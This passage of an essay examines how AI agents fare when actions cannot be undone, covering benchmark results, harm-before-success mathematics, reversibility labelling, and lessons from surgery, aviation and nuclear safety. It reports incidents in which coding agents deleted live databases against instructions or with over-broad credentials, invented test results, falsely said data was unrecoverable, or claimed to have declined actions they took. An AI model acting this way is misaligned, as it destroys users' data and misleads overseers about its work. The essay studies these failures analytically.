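At the release in March 2026, the best AI models scored below 1% on the foundation's private games. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.40%, GPT-5.4 0.20% and Grok 4.20 0.10%.

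In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% on one harness and 99.9% on another. On the Standard harness, which is the same for every developer's models, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and uses OpenAI's own method to condense long conversations.

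| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Both harnesses used the same model and the same games, so the difference in scores comes from what Astra could carry over between moves. An agent that loses its reasoning may have to work out or test a rule again, and each test uses an action. The Standard score is better for comparing developers' models, while the Provider Adapter score is closer to what Astra can do with its usual software.

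In the Provider Adapter run at maximum effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels and averaged 51.7% fewer actions per level. An agent that tried moves until something worked could not do this, because every wrong move would add to its action count. Astra must have learned the rules from a few moves and then chosen most of the rest well.

Its notes show part of how it did so. In one game, Astra recorded the lengths of several mechanisms and then wrote a plan in the strict sense, listing which to extend, retract and shorten, in order. ARC Prize also tried Astra in a separate harness where it could run code. In a maze with guards and patrols, it wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the patrols, and used a fourth to check its predictions against the game.

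These programs were world models that Astra built while playing. A program that searches through thousands of routes in a simulated maze is still using trial and error, but its failures happen in the simulation and use no moves in the game. ARC-AGI-3 does not distinguish this kind of search from seeing the right route at once. For people worried about serious mistakes, that distinction matters less than whether the agent can avoid them in the real environment.

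An agent may not need to write such a program. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, compared agents on the 25 public games. One version only had to keep a written description of the rules, though it could also run small pieces of code. The most demanding version had to write the whole game as a program, simplify it repeatedly and check that the program reproduced every screen the agent had already seen. This check reuses old feedback and requires no new actions.

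With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, both versions finished all 183 levels. The version with the written description took 10,111 actions, compared with 17,135 for the human baseline. The demanding version took 7,758 actions but used over three times as much computing, by Rodionov's measure. An earlier agent with GPT-5.5, described in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026), fully solved only 15 of the 25 games.

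Rodionov played each game only once per setting, and single runs can go badly wrong. In a set of runs he threw out after a computer failure, one agent spent 1,008 actions on a level with a baseline of 61. GPT-5.6 Sol also came out after the public games, so its training data may include them.

The games are much tidier than most work. The same action in the same state always has the same result, nothing moves until the player does, and each game has a definite end. An agent that has worked out the rules exactly can predict the result of fifty moves as reliably as the result of one. An agent working for a wholesaler cannot learn customers' behaviour as exactly as Astra learned the games. ARC Prize does not claim that the result shows general intelligence.

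### Can blind play win?

In *Explore Before You Solve* (May 2026), Liew argues that the 25 public games don't test exploration because simple strategies can beat all of them. Liew reports winning ten games with a single blind action, five after one test action, and most of the rest by repeating the same action up to 200 times.

No player can legitimately finish a game of six or more levels with one action. If players could, a high score on the public set would be weak evidence of planning ability. Liew's calculation probably ignores the number of levels, because each "solved" game contributes exactly $1.15^2$, the maximum for a single level.

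Some of the wins also came from software faults. In 18 games, a click with no coordinates crashed the game, and the software reported the crash as a win. Liew discloses this and excludes the deliberate crashes from the scores. However, the software also logged an error just before each of the first wins in the game that Liew's agent solved most reliably, so the fault may have affected those wins. Liew also tried 200 random actions in each of the 25 games and won none.

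ARC Prize's developers tested the games with far more random play, up to a million steps, and required that it beat no level beyond the introductory ones. This is better evidence about the levels than Liew's results, although it comes from the people who made the games.

Liew is still right that the public set is a poor test, and ARC Prize agrees. It made those games easier than the hidden ones, leaves them out of its official scores and has released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves. Anyone who reports a score on public games should also report scores for random play and for repeating a single action.

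### Five changes to a test

The lock with six dials shows how to tell the two abilities apart. Someone who has worked out the code and someone who turns each dial until it clicks will both open the lock, so a test that records only success gives them the same mark. Small changes to the test separate them:

| Version of the test | She works out the code first | She tries digits |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks, and only success counts | Opens | Opens |
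| Clicks, and every setting counts | 6 settings | 33 settings on average |
| No clicks | 1 combination | 500,000 combinations on average |
| Clicks, but the lock jams after three wrong entries | Opens | Opens 28 times in a million |

Researchers have made similar changes to tests of agents, though each change affects more than the ability of interest.

One test is to vary the number of attempts. An agent that plans well should succeed early and gain little from extra attempts, while one that relies on retrying should start with a low success rate and improve. VRL-Bench gave agents up to six attempts, and the Erdős problems in the section on sampling had several attempts each. But a flat success rate may also come from an agent that repeats its first mistake, or from tasks that are impossible for it. A rising success rate may come from learning instead of extra chances, so the test needs a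 comparison with plain retry, as in VRL-Bench. Each attempt should also have a fixed limit on actions, because otherwise an agent can do all its retrying inside the first one.

One way is to withhold feedback. Miró López-Feliu and colleagues asked models for complete plans, and Zhong and colleagues hid the tests in *ImpossibleBench*. In an unfamiliar game, though, even an agent that plans well cannot know what the buttons do without feedback. A fairer test would let the agent explore first, then ask it for all the moves for the next level and play them without showing it the results. Even then, a single mistake in writing out a long answer may make it fail.

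The comparison agent must also be able to act. Liew compared an agent that explored with one that didn't. The second scored zero because its instructions required a hypothesis before acting, and it could form one only by exploring, so it never made a move. A larger model that acted without exploring won one of the five games in that comparison.

A test can help separate planning from retrying by removing resets. Miró López-Feliu and colleagues came closest to this when they ended a run at the first illegal action. The low scores of their step-by-step agents may reflect habits from environments where mistakes are harmless, and not just weak lookahead. To tell these causes apart, a researcher could tell half of the agents, clearly and repeatedly, that the first error ends the run. The task also has to contain dead ends. In Blocksworld, an agent that can't reset can still undo any move with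 further moves.

A test can penalize each action an agent takes. ARC-AGI-3 does this, but it counts the actions used to learn the rules together with those used to reach the goal. An agent that learns quickly and plans badly can therefore get the same score as one that learns slowly and plans well. For human players, the foundation already separates learning from planning by comparing a first playthrough with the best possible one by a player who knows the game. The difference is the number of actions used for learning. An AI agent could play each level twice, keeping its notes, so that the second run mostly measures planning. The gap between Astra's scores with two harnesses shows that memory also affects the score, so both runs would need the same harness.

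**Renaming the actions** in a puzzle makes it harder to recognise, which helps test whether a model does well because it remembers the puzzle. When Corrêa and colleagues renamed the actions in their planning tasks, GPT-5 solved about a quarter fewer, while Gemini 3.1 Pro lost little. Rabanser and colleagues changed the names and formats of the tools in their agents' tasks and found little effect on most models. But a name like "unstack" also describes what the action does, so a model's score can drop because it has lost that information. A small drop doesn't rule out memory either, since Gemini recognised some of the puzzles despite the new names.

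None of these studies made all five changes with the same models and tasks. Each change can be present or absent, which gives 32 combinations. By the formula in the section on noisy feedback, detecting a change that moves success from 50% to 60% takes about 770 runs in all, and the same runs can test all five changes if they are spread evenly over the combinations. Detecting whether one change alters the effect of another by ten points, such as whether losing resets lowers success more when feedback is missing, takes about four times as many runs, or about 3,100. Astra's 99.9% result cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. At that price, 3,100 runs would cost around $1 million.

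## What changes when an action cannot be undone?

When the lock in the earlier example jams, the person trying it loses only the chance to try again. But an agent working on live systems may delete the only copy of a customer's records or pay the wrong person, and succeeding on a later attempt will not bring back the records or the money.

### Success before harm

Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds with probability $p$, does irreparable harm with probability $q$, and otherwise fails harmlessly. If attempts are independent, an agent that keeps trying succeeds on attempt $k+1$ when its first $k$ attempts fail harmlessly and the next one works. Adding up these cases gives its chance of succeeding before it does harm:

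$$\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}(1-p-q)^k\,p = \frac{p}{p+q}.$$

Harmless failures drop out because each one leaves the agent where it was. Only success or harm ends the series, and the first is $p/q$ times as likely as the second. With $q$ at 2%, the formula gives:

| Chance of success per attempt | Success comes first | Harm comes first | Attempts on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 91% | 9% | 4.5 |
| 5% | 71% | 29% | 14 |
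| 2% | 50% | 50% | 25 |
| 1% | 33% | 67% | 33 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 95% | 48 |

If $q$ were zero, the agent would eventually succeed in every row. When harm is possible, retrying works well only if harm is much less likely than success.

Even a 91% chance of success may be too low. If success gains the user $V$ and harm loses them $H$, an attempt is worth making on average only if $pV > qH$, or $p/q > H/V$. Suppose a success saves the user one hour, and harm means forty hours of rebuilding lost work. Then $p$ must be more than forty times $q$. In the top row it is only ten times $q$, so the user should not let the agent start.

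The formula also assumes that the odds stay the same, but a run of failures is evidence that the task is hard. Suppose $p$ is 20% on half of an agent's tasks and zero on the other half, and $q$ is 2% on all of them. After ten harmless failures, there is only a 9% chance that the agent is working on a task it can do. Its eleventh attempt is about as likely to do harm as to succeed.

An agent can find an action that works by retrying, but it can find out which actions do harm only by doing the harm. Testers have a similar problem when they measure $q$, the probability that an attempt does harm. To be 95% confident that $q$ is below 0.1%, they need about 3,000 attempts in a row without harm.

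### Four classes of action

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort an agent's actions by what it would take to undo them:

| Class | An agent's action | If it was a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| No effect on the world | Reads a file or queries a database | Nothing to undo |
| Exactly undoable | Creates a file | Deletes the file |
| Repairable at a cost | Emails a customer or books a ticket | Sends a correction, or cancels for a fee |
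| Beyond repair | Deletes data that has no backup | Nothing restores it |

A duplicate charge, like those in the section on late feedback, usually belongs in the third class, because the company can refund it. (Zhai and colleagues call the first class "idempotent", which normally describes an action that has no further effect when repeated.)

Zhai and colleagues prove that once an agent has taken an action in the third class, no planner can avoid the cost of repairing it, and that an action in the fourth class cannot be repaired at all. Both results follow almost directly from the definitions, and they apply only after the action has been taken. A better planner can still avoid the action or leave it until last. Zhai and colleagues recommend putting off irreversible steps and building tools that can undo their own actions.

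One study looked at users who change their minds while an agent is working. In simulated tasks, the agent went back only as far as the first action that conflicted with the new request. This worked about as well as starting over and discarded 14.6 times fewer completed steps.

The idea of reversibility is older than language models. *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) traces it to classical planning, where an action is reversible if some sequence of later actions restores the earlier state. Reinforcement learning researchers then looked for ways for agents to learn which actions are reversible. In a 2017 method by Eysenbach and colleagues, an agent estimates how well it could get back to its starting point, which helps it avoid places it can't reliably leave. Another method, relative reachability, penalises an agent for reducing the range of states it can still reach, as the woman in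 the office building did when she let the courtyard door lock behind her.

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) propose that developers label every tool by reversibility, from R0 for reading to R4 for effects such as sending content to outsiders. They drafted labels for 536 tools, placing 62% in R0 and 21% in R4. An agent's harness can use the labels to decide when to ask a person for approval.

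Agreeing on the labels is hard. When Sufi reviewed 148 of them, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had suggested, only 75 matched the draft labels. The labels also did not reduce interruptions. In recordings of 1,209 harmless runs, a harness using them would have asked for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simple rule that separates reading from writing.

The proposal is more useful for its definition of an exact undo, which requires that someone has recorded the earlier state in full, that the agent or user can restore it without outside help, and that no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Even then, an undo can do damage. In the researchers' tests, restoring a saved copy of a file erased whatever a colleague had added since. Merging the two versions saved the colleague's work when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but someone still had to resolve overlapping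 edits.

A harness can also block any action that has no known way to be undone. Kang and colleagues tested this with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Average scores rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and business. Weaker models handling airline requests gained most. The strongest models often did worse, perhaps because many legitimate requests require an action that can't be undone. The scores measure completed tasks, so they don't show how much harm the block prevented.

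### What agents have destroyed

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs. According to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, the agent did this during a code freeze, after repeated instructions not to change anything. It also reportedly invented test results and said the data could not be restored.

This last claim was false. The blogger Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin tried the restore anyway and got his data back. The Stack, a technology news site, pointed out that Replit had already documented that its rollback feature covered database changes. The agent's mistake about what it could undo might have harmed Lemkin more than the deletion itself. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit then separated development databases from live ones and began work on a mode that lets users plan with the agent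 without risking their code.

A similar accident happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. The agent, running in the code editor Cursor and reportedly using Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a separate copy for testing. According to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, the agent ran into a credentials problem and tried to solve it without asking. It used an access token that had much broader powers than its purpose required, and deleted the live database with a single command. The backups were on the same storage volume, so they were deleted too.

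Techzine reported that some months of data were not fully recoverable, but the hosting company, Railway, later restored all of it. Railway explained that users who deleted a volume through its website could undo the deletion within 48 hours, while the same deletion through its programming interface took effect at once. It has since added the same delay to deletions through the programming interface.

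Whether an action can be undone can depend on how an agent performs it and on who holds a copy of the data. Eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer lost a volume through the same interface. In the support thread *Postgres volume lost*, a Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent. PocketOS got its data back because Railway had kept a snapshot. When a different customer accidentally deleted data from inside a database and asked for the same help, staff replied in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup* that this was a very different case. Nobody in either thread said that an agent was responsible.

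In other cases in 2026, the losses seem to have lasted longer. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), reports that in July Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one, and that backups restored only part of the data. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, another agent wiped months of editing work. People supervising an agent may also have little time to step in. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* describes a developer's claim that Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds.

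These reports give no estimate of $q$, because they don't count the runs that went well. They do show that recovery depended mostly on arrangements made before the agent started, such as a separate backup or a delay before deletion.

### Do agents recognise the moment?

An agent would need fewer of these arrangements if it knew when to stop. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability with 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should act on one task in each pair. The other is identical except for one change that makes acting wrong, such as a missing detail, a failed tool or contradictory instructions, so the agent should refuse or ask. An agent passes a pair only if it gets both tasks right, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

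The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. On average, the models were right 80.6% of the time when they should have acted and 59.1% of the time when they should have held back. Only Opus 4.7 did better at holding back than at acting.

In one task, the user asks the agent to cancel a flight and book another, but the instructions for the new booking contradict each other. Seven models cancelled the flight before they pointed out the contradiction. An agent that checks the new booking first, or makes it before cancelling the old one, leaves the passenger with a seat even if the new booking fails.

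In 2.6% of the runs in which the agent should not have acted, it took the action and then reported that it had declined. For GPT-5.1, this happened in about 10% of such runs where the task involved changing something. When this happens, a repairable mistake may go unnoticed until it is too late to fix.

The agents often had the information they needed to stop. In tasks where the reason to stop came up only during the work, 74% of the failures came after a tool had returned that reason. Three models also tried to transfer $5 million from a simulated bank account, and the transfer failed only because the account didn't have enough money.

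Models were no better at holding back when the task would change something (58.5%) than when it only asked for information (61.8%). This suggests they do not become more careful when more is at stake. But the two sets of tasks differed in other ways, and Liu and colleagues did not compare the same action with and without a way to undo it. A language model wrote the tasks and another graded the replies, although human reviewers rated 94% to 98% of a sample as well designed.

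Agents may have learned to press on because tests reward it. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) point out in *Designing for Doubt* that many benchmarks check only the final result. An agent that correctly guesses a missing record number scores the same as one that looked it up, and an agent that stops to ask may score nothing.

One proposed safeguard checks each action before the agent takes it, and blocks the action if a required detail is missing, the agent can't confirm the current state, or nobody has authorised a serious step. The agent then has to ask, verify or hand over to a person. Across 144 test scenarios, the check blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions and left 75% to 92% of authorised tasks usable.

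Such a check can help a lot even if it is often wrong. An agent with $p$ at 1% and $q$ at 2% succeeds before it causes harm only a third of the time. If a check stops nine in ten harmful attempts and one in five successful ones, $p$ falls to 0.8% and $q$ to 0.2%, and the agent succeeds first 80% of the time. Real hazards may be harder to spot than those in the scenarios, though.

### Rehearsing instead of retrying

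If an agent gets only one try on the real system, it can make its mistakes somewhere else first. It has several options:

- A copy of the system, such as a duplicate database, lets the agent run the real commands on data that doesn't matter.
- A dry run reports what a command would do without doing it. For example, a clean-up command can list the files it would delete.
- Simulated tools return made-up responses. In ToolEmu, a research system from 2023, a language model plays the part of tools such as a bank or an email service.
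- A learned world model, trained on records of real systems, predicts how a system would respond to an action.

Suppose the agent retries on a copy until a plan works there, then carries out that plan once on the original. If a fraction $t$ of the plans that work on the copy also work on the original, the agent succeeds with probability $t$, compared with $p/(p+q)$ if it retries on the original. When $p$ is 1% and $q$ is 2%, retrying on the original succeeds 33% of the time, so a copy with $t$ at 50% is better. When $p$ is 20% and $q$ is still 2%, $t$ has to reach 91% before rehearsing is better. These figures slightly understate the value of rehearsing, because a plan that fails on the original may do no harm, and the agent can then try another.

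A copy is safe only if the agent can't reach the original from it. The PocketOS agent was working in a test environment when it found a token that worked on the live system, and Claude Opus 5 reportedly confused the two. A dry run is accurate only when it runs. If someone saves a new file in the folder before the real clean-up starts, the agent may delete it even though it was not on its list.

Learned simulators are still rough. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a model that Alibaba's Qwen Team trained on more than 10 million records of agents' interactions with software. The model predicts what the system would return, given what has happened so far and the agent's next action. The researchers compared its predictions with real responses in 2,170 cases, using a language model to score each prediction for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness.

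The larger Qwen-AgentWorld model scored 58.7 out of 100, just ahead of GPT-5.4 at 58.3. The table shows the best score that any tested model reached on four of the seven kinds of environment:

| Environment | Best score |
|---|---|
| Calls to software tools | 70.1 |
| Software engineering | 68.5 |
| Command line | 59.2 |
| Web search | 37.8 |

These scores measure how closely a prediction resembles the real response, so a score of 59 does not mean that the model is right 59% of the time. Factual accuracy was the weakest of the five qualities, which is a serious problem when rehearsing an action. A simulated database can return a correctly formatted message that 12 rows were deleted when the real command would delete 12,000.

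The simulator also needs a detailed description of the starting state, which the researchers call the bottleneck. To warn the PocketOS agent, a simulator would have needed a description that included two facts: the token worked on the live system, and the backups were on the same volume. The agent had not checked either fact, so it could not have included them. A real copy of the system would at least let the agent find any such facts that the copy preserved.

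Inaccurate simulators can still be good for practice, because learning good habits requires much less accuracy than predicting what a particular command will do. The Qwen Team trained a search agent entirely in simulated worlds with made-up websites and facts, and its score on real search tasks rose from 34.0 to 50.3. An agent trained with a live search engine scored 45.6. The simulated search results left out full answers, so the first agent learned to open pages and read them. For tool use, though, simulators without such detailed instructions gave little or no benefit.

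An agent can also rehearse an action in its reasoning by forecasting the result, but the forecast may not be a real prediction. In *Internalizing the Future*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that when they taught a small model to write forecasts only late in its training, it learned the format without learning to predict, and its forecasts were often wrong or misleading. The model did better when it started practicing prediction earlier. An agent may therefore write "this will only affect test data" without having predicted what its action will do.

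Rehearsing an action on a copy may miss a problem if the copy differs from the original in a way that matters. Suppose a change to an online shop's database locks a table while it processes 1,000 rows a second. The lock would last one second on a test copy with 1,000 rows, but on the live table with 10 million rows it would shut the shop for nearly three hours. Repeating the rehearsal would not reveal this, because every rehearsal uses the same small table.

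Retrying on the copy can make the problem worse, much as retrying against a weak test does. The agent keeps changing its plan until it works there, and the final plan may depend on a quirk of the copy, such as a password that is the same for every account. The copy also has no customers. An agent can rehearse sending 10,000 renewal notices and confirm that every message goes out correctly, but it will not learn how many customers will cancel after reading them.

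## How do high-stakes professions cope without second attempts?

A surgeon who cuts the wrong artery cannot start the operation over, and a pilot whose engine fails just after take-off cannot begin the flight again. But people in such jobs still learn by trial and error, since a surgeon may have done hundreds of operations before a patient's only one. They arrange to make most of their errors in practice or early enough to turn back, and they learn from errors other people have made.

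### Making the mistakes in a simulator

An airline pilot may go a whole career without an engine failure at take-off. In a flight simulator, an instructor can cause that failure ten times in an afternoon and reset the machine whenever the crew crashes.

A simulator can also expose mistakes in the rules people work by. About two weeks before the first Moon landing in July 1969, trainers in Houston simulated an unfamiliar alarm from the lunar module's computer during the descent. Steve Bales, the controller responsible for guidance, called for an abort. The trainers told the team afterwards that the computer had still been running its essential tasks, so the abort was a mistake. The flight director, Gene Kranz, had the controllers write down the right response to every such alarm.

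Medical researchers have measured how far practice of this kind carries over to real work. *Technology-Enhanced Simulation for Health Professions Education* (Cook, Hatala and colleagues, 2011) pooled 609 studies of 35,226 trainees, who practised on mannequins, plastic models, virtual-reality machines, animals or cadavers. The table gives effect sizes compared with no such training. An effect size is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary.

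| What the studies measured | All studies | Randomised trials only |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 1.20 | 0.63 |
| Speed on practice tasks | 1.14 | 0.75 |
| Technique on practice tasks | 1.09 | 0.98 |
| Quality of the result on practice tasks | 1.18 | 0.76 |
| Speed with real patients | 0.79 | 1.01 |
| Other behaviour with real patients | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| What happened to the patients | 0.50 | 0.37 |

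If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.98 means the average trained person did better than about 84% of untrained people, and an effect of 0.37 means better than about 64%. In the randomised trials, the effect shrinks most between how trainees treat patients and how the patients fare, probably because the outcome also depends on the illness and the rest of the team.

The figures for all studies are probably too high, because two-thirds of the studies tested one group before and after training, without a control group. Most studies also tested skills on the simulator the trainees had practised on, and only 32 measured effects on patients. A later review, *Technology-enhanced simulation for healthcare professionals* (Mitchell and Ivimey-Cook, 2023), compared simulation with traditional teaching, a harder test, and found an overall effect of 0.80 across 59 randomised trials. But the trials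 tested people immediately after training, and the review calls for better evidence on patients.

Few of Cook's studies had negative results. In two that did, trainees practised one operation and were tested on another, for example gall bladder removal and then appendix removal. In a third, the researchers doubted that their simulator was realistic enough.

### Checklists

Professions use simulators to prepare people for problems that are hard to handle, and checklists for steps that are easy to do and easy to forget. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the surgical team confirms aloud at three pauses: before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. At the second pause, for instance, the team confirms the patient's identity, the site of the operation and whether the patient has had antibiotics in the past hour.

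*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser et al., 2009) compared operations at eight hospitals in eight countries, rich and poor, before and after the hospitals introduced the checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan et al., 2014) made the same kind of comparison in 101 hospitals, after the province began to require public reports on checklist use.

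| | Eight hospitals | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Patients or operations, before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5%, then 0.8% | 0.71%, then 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0%, then 7.0% | 3.86%, then 3.82% |

The fall in deaths in Ontario was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the odds of death runs from a 20% decrease to a 3% increase, which is consistent with a modest benefit but not with the near-halving that Haynes and colleagues found.

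One explanation is that Ontario's teams did not really use the checklist. Hospitals reported using it in at least 98% of operations, but the province did not require team training. According to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*, the patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape doubted those reports. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed a compulsory checklist in only 39% of operations. Deaths there fell only among patients with complete checklists, but much of that is probably due to selection, because teams may well skip items in desperate emergencies.

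Ontario's hospitals also had less room to improve. At one of the eight original hospitals, the share of patients who got antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% to 96%, and wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. At the four original hospitals in rich countries, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could be chance. In Ontario, 61% of operations were day surgery, where few patients die.

The original study may also have overstated the benefit, because it had no control group and people often work better when they know they are being studied. Haynes and colleagues found that having an observer in the room made no difference, but teams without an observer still knew their hospital was taking part.

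The two sides debated the checklist in *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (Urbach, Dimick and colleagues, 2019). Haynes and his co-author Atul Gawande pointed to Scotland, where deaths after inpatient surgery fell by 39% during a programme that helped hospitals use the checklist, with no such change among patients who did not have surgery. Urbach and Justin Dimick replied that the one randomised trial, in two hospitals, found no significant fall in deaths. The trial did find fewer complications, but it left out patients whose teams had not followed the checklist.

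The checklist probably helps teams that learn to use it, though nobody has measured well by how much. Ordering teams to fill it in seems to help much less, because people can tick a box without doing the check.

### Learning from other people's near misses

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood what their clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

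In 1976 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, to which pilots, controllers and mechanics can report mistakes in confidence. NASA runs it, because few pilots would report their own mistakes to the agency that can suspend them. NASA removes the names before it shares a report, and the FAA usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation that the pilot reports within ten days. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

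Crew reports can reveal a danger before it causes a crash. Suppose, to take invented figures, that a misleading chart causes the same mistake on one flight in 100,000, and one such mistake in 300 ends in a crash. A pilot who makes 15,000 flights has about a 14% chance of ever making the mistake, so most pilots won't learn about it from their own experience. But with ten million flights a year, there are 100 mistakes a year and, on average, a crash every three years. Even if crews report only one mistake in ten, the industry gets an average of about 30 warnings before a crash.

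A near miss is useful only if the lesson reaches the people who need it. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and misleading readings led the operators to cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was at low power, and the crew found the fault in time. Engineers at the manufacturer wrote memos asking for better instructions, but the operators of a similar reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania never received the warning. In March 1979, a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, the operators also cut back the cooling, and about half of the core melted.

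At Three Mile Island, a light on the control panel misled the operators. It went out when the signal to close a valve was sent, whether or not the valve had closed. An agent makes the same error when it assumes its click has registered. After the accident, the American nuclear industry founded an institute whose tasks include circulating reports of such events among plants.

### Margins and staged commitment

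People can also set up an attempt so that a single failure doesn't ruin it. Suppose a power station has two backup generators in its basement, and each fails to start one time in 100. If the failures are independent, both fail one time in 10,000. If there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flood that disables both, the combined risk is about 1.1 in 1,000, which is eleven times as high. A third generator in the same basement would hardly help. At Fukushima in 2011, a tsunami flooded emergency generators for several reactors at once.

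Another method is to keep the option of turning back for as long as possible and to know exactly when it ends. Before each take-off, an airline crew works out a decision speed. If an engine fails below that speed, they can still stop on the runway. Above it, they continue, because the aircraft can climb on its remaining engines. Aircraft carrier landings are designed to allow a second attempt. The pilot goes to full power on touching the deck so that the aircraft can take off again if its hook misses the cables.

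Operators who start up a nuclear reactor can get feedback about the critical point before they reach it. Each fission causes on average $k$ further fissions, and at $k = 1$ the chain reaction sustains itself. Below that point, with a small steady source of neutrons in the core, the reading on a neutron detector settles at

$$C \propto \frac{1}{1-k}.$$

If the detector reads 100 counts a second at $k = 0.90$, it will read 200 at 0.95, 400 at 0.975 and 800 at 0.9875. Like the clicking lock, it shows partial progress, since each doubling means that the operators have covered half of the remaining distance to the critical point. They plot $1/C$, which falls to zero at that point, and extend the line to predict where they will reach it. They then withdraw the control rods in steps and stop if the readings depart from the prediction.

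Apollo 11 combined these methods. Two months before the landing, the crew of Apollo 10 had flown a lunar module to within about 15 kilometres of the surface and come back. On the landing flight itself, the controllers reported "go" or "no go" before each step that would close off a way home:

| Stage | If something is wrong |
|---|---|
| Before the main descent | Stay in orbit and rejoin the command module |
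| During the descent | Abort and climb back to orbit |
| Last moments above the ground | An abort may come too late |
| Just after touchdown | Lift off at once, with the command module still in reach |
| Lift-off from the Moon | No alternative, because the module had one ascent engine |

During the descent, the computer raised an alarm related to the one in the simulation. This time Bales and his colleagues had their list, and he called "go". Neil Armstrong then had to fly past a field of boulders and landed with less than a minute of hovering fuel left. For the ascent engine, which had no backup, engineers chose propellants that ignite on contact, so it didn't need an ignition system that could fail.

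### Can people avoid disasters without having any?

Each of these methods draws on trial and error but is meant to eliminate one kind of error entirely. People have disputed whether that is possible, or even desirable, since the Three Mile Island accident.

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky wrote a letter to the magazine *American Scientist* four days after the accident began. In *Trial Without Error* (1979), he argues that "Without error there is no learning", so a society that allows a new technology only when it is guaranteed to be harmless will allow nothing new. Fewer trials also leave more faults undiscovered. People can imagine far more harms than actually occur, so guarding against them all uses up the resources needed to recover from the unexpected ones. He quotes Herbert Simon's description of the world as "the greatest storehouse of knowledge".

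Wildavsky wanted to guard against the most likely and most dangerous harms and handle the rest through resilience, the capacity to overcome difficulties after they occur. In his later book, *Searching for Safety*, he agrees that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. AEI, an American think tank, quotes his rule that the stability of the whole depends on risk-taking in the parts.

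That rule works only if the parts fail separately. Suppose 1,000 companies each try a new process that has a 1% chance of ruining the company. About ten fail, and the rest learn from them. If the companies are so closely connected that one failure ruins them all, the chance that any survive to learn from the trials is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.004%.

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that systems that are both complex and tightly coupled will sometimes have serious accidents however well people run them. In a complex system, small failures can combine in ways that no designer foresaw and no operator can immediately understand. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another too fast for anyone to intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple, and a nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled.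 Extra safety devices can make things worse by adding parts that interact. Perrow recommended giving up nuclear power.

A group at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, replied by studying organisations that seemed to be exceptions: air traffic control, an electricity company with a nuclear plant, and aircraft carriers. Their worst possible failures were too harmful to learn from by trial and error, yet such failures were rare. Staff trained constantly and had overlapping duties, and in an emergency authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, in *Managing the Unexpected* (2001), stress that such organisations treat small failures as signs of larger ones. In one well-known case, a seaman on a carrier reported that he had lost a tool on the deck, where an engine could suck it in. The crew diverted aircraft to bases on land until they found the tool,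 and the seaman received a commendation.

The record cannot easily settle the matter, partly because the researchers chose organisations that had done well. Suppose a reactor has a serious accident on average once in 3,000 years of operation. A country with 100 reactors would have about an even chance of going twenty years without one, so a clean record of that length fits either theory. Perrow's claim is also hard to refute, because he says only that accidents will happen "sometimes", without specifying a period in which one should occur.

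The reliability researchers and Wildavsky may disagree less than they seem to. A carrier crew that reports every lost tool has hundreds of small errors to learn from, and it tries to prevent only those that would sink the ship. Perrow's objection is more serious for new technologies, because nobody yet knows which small failures can combine into large ones.

### What AI agents have of this

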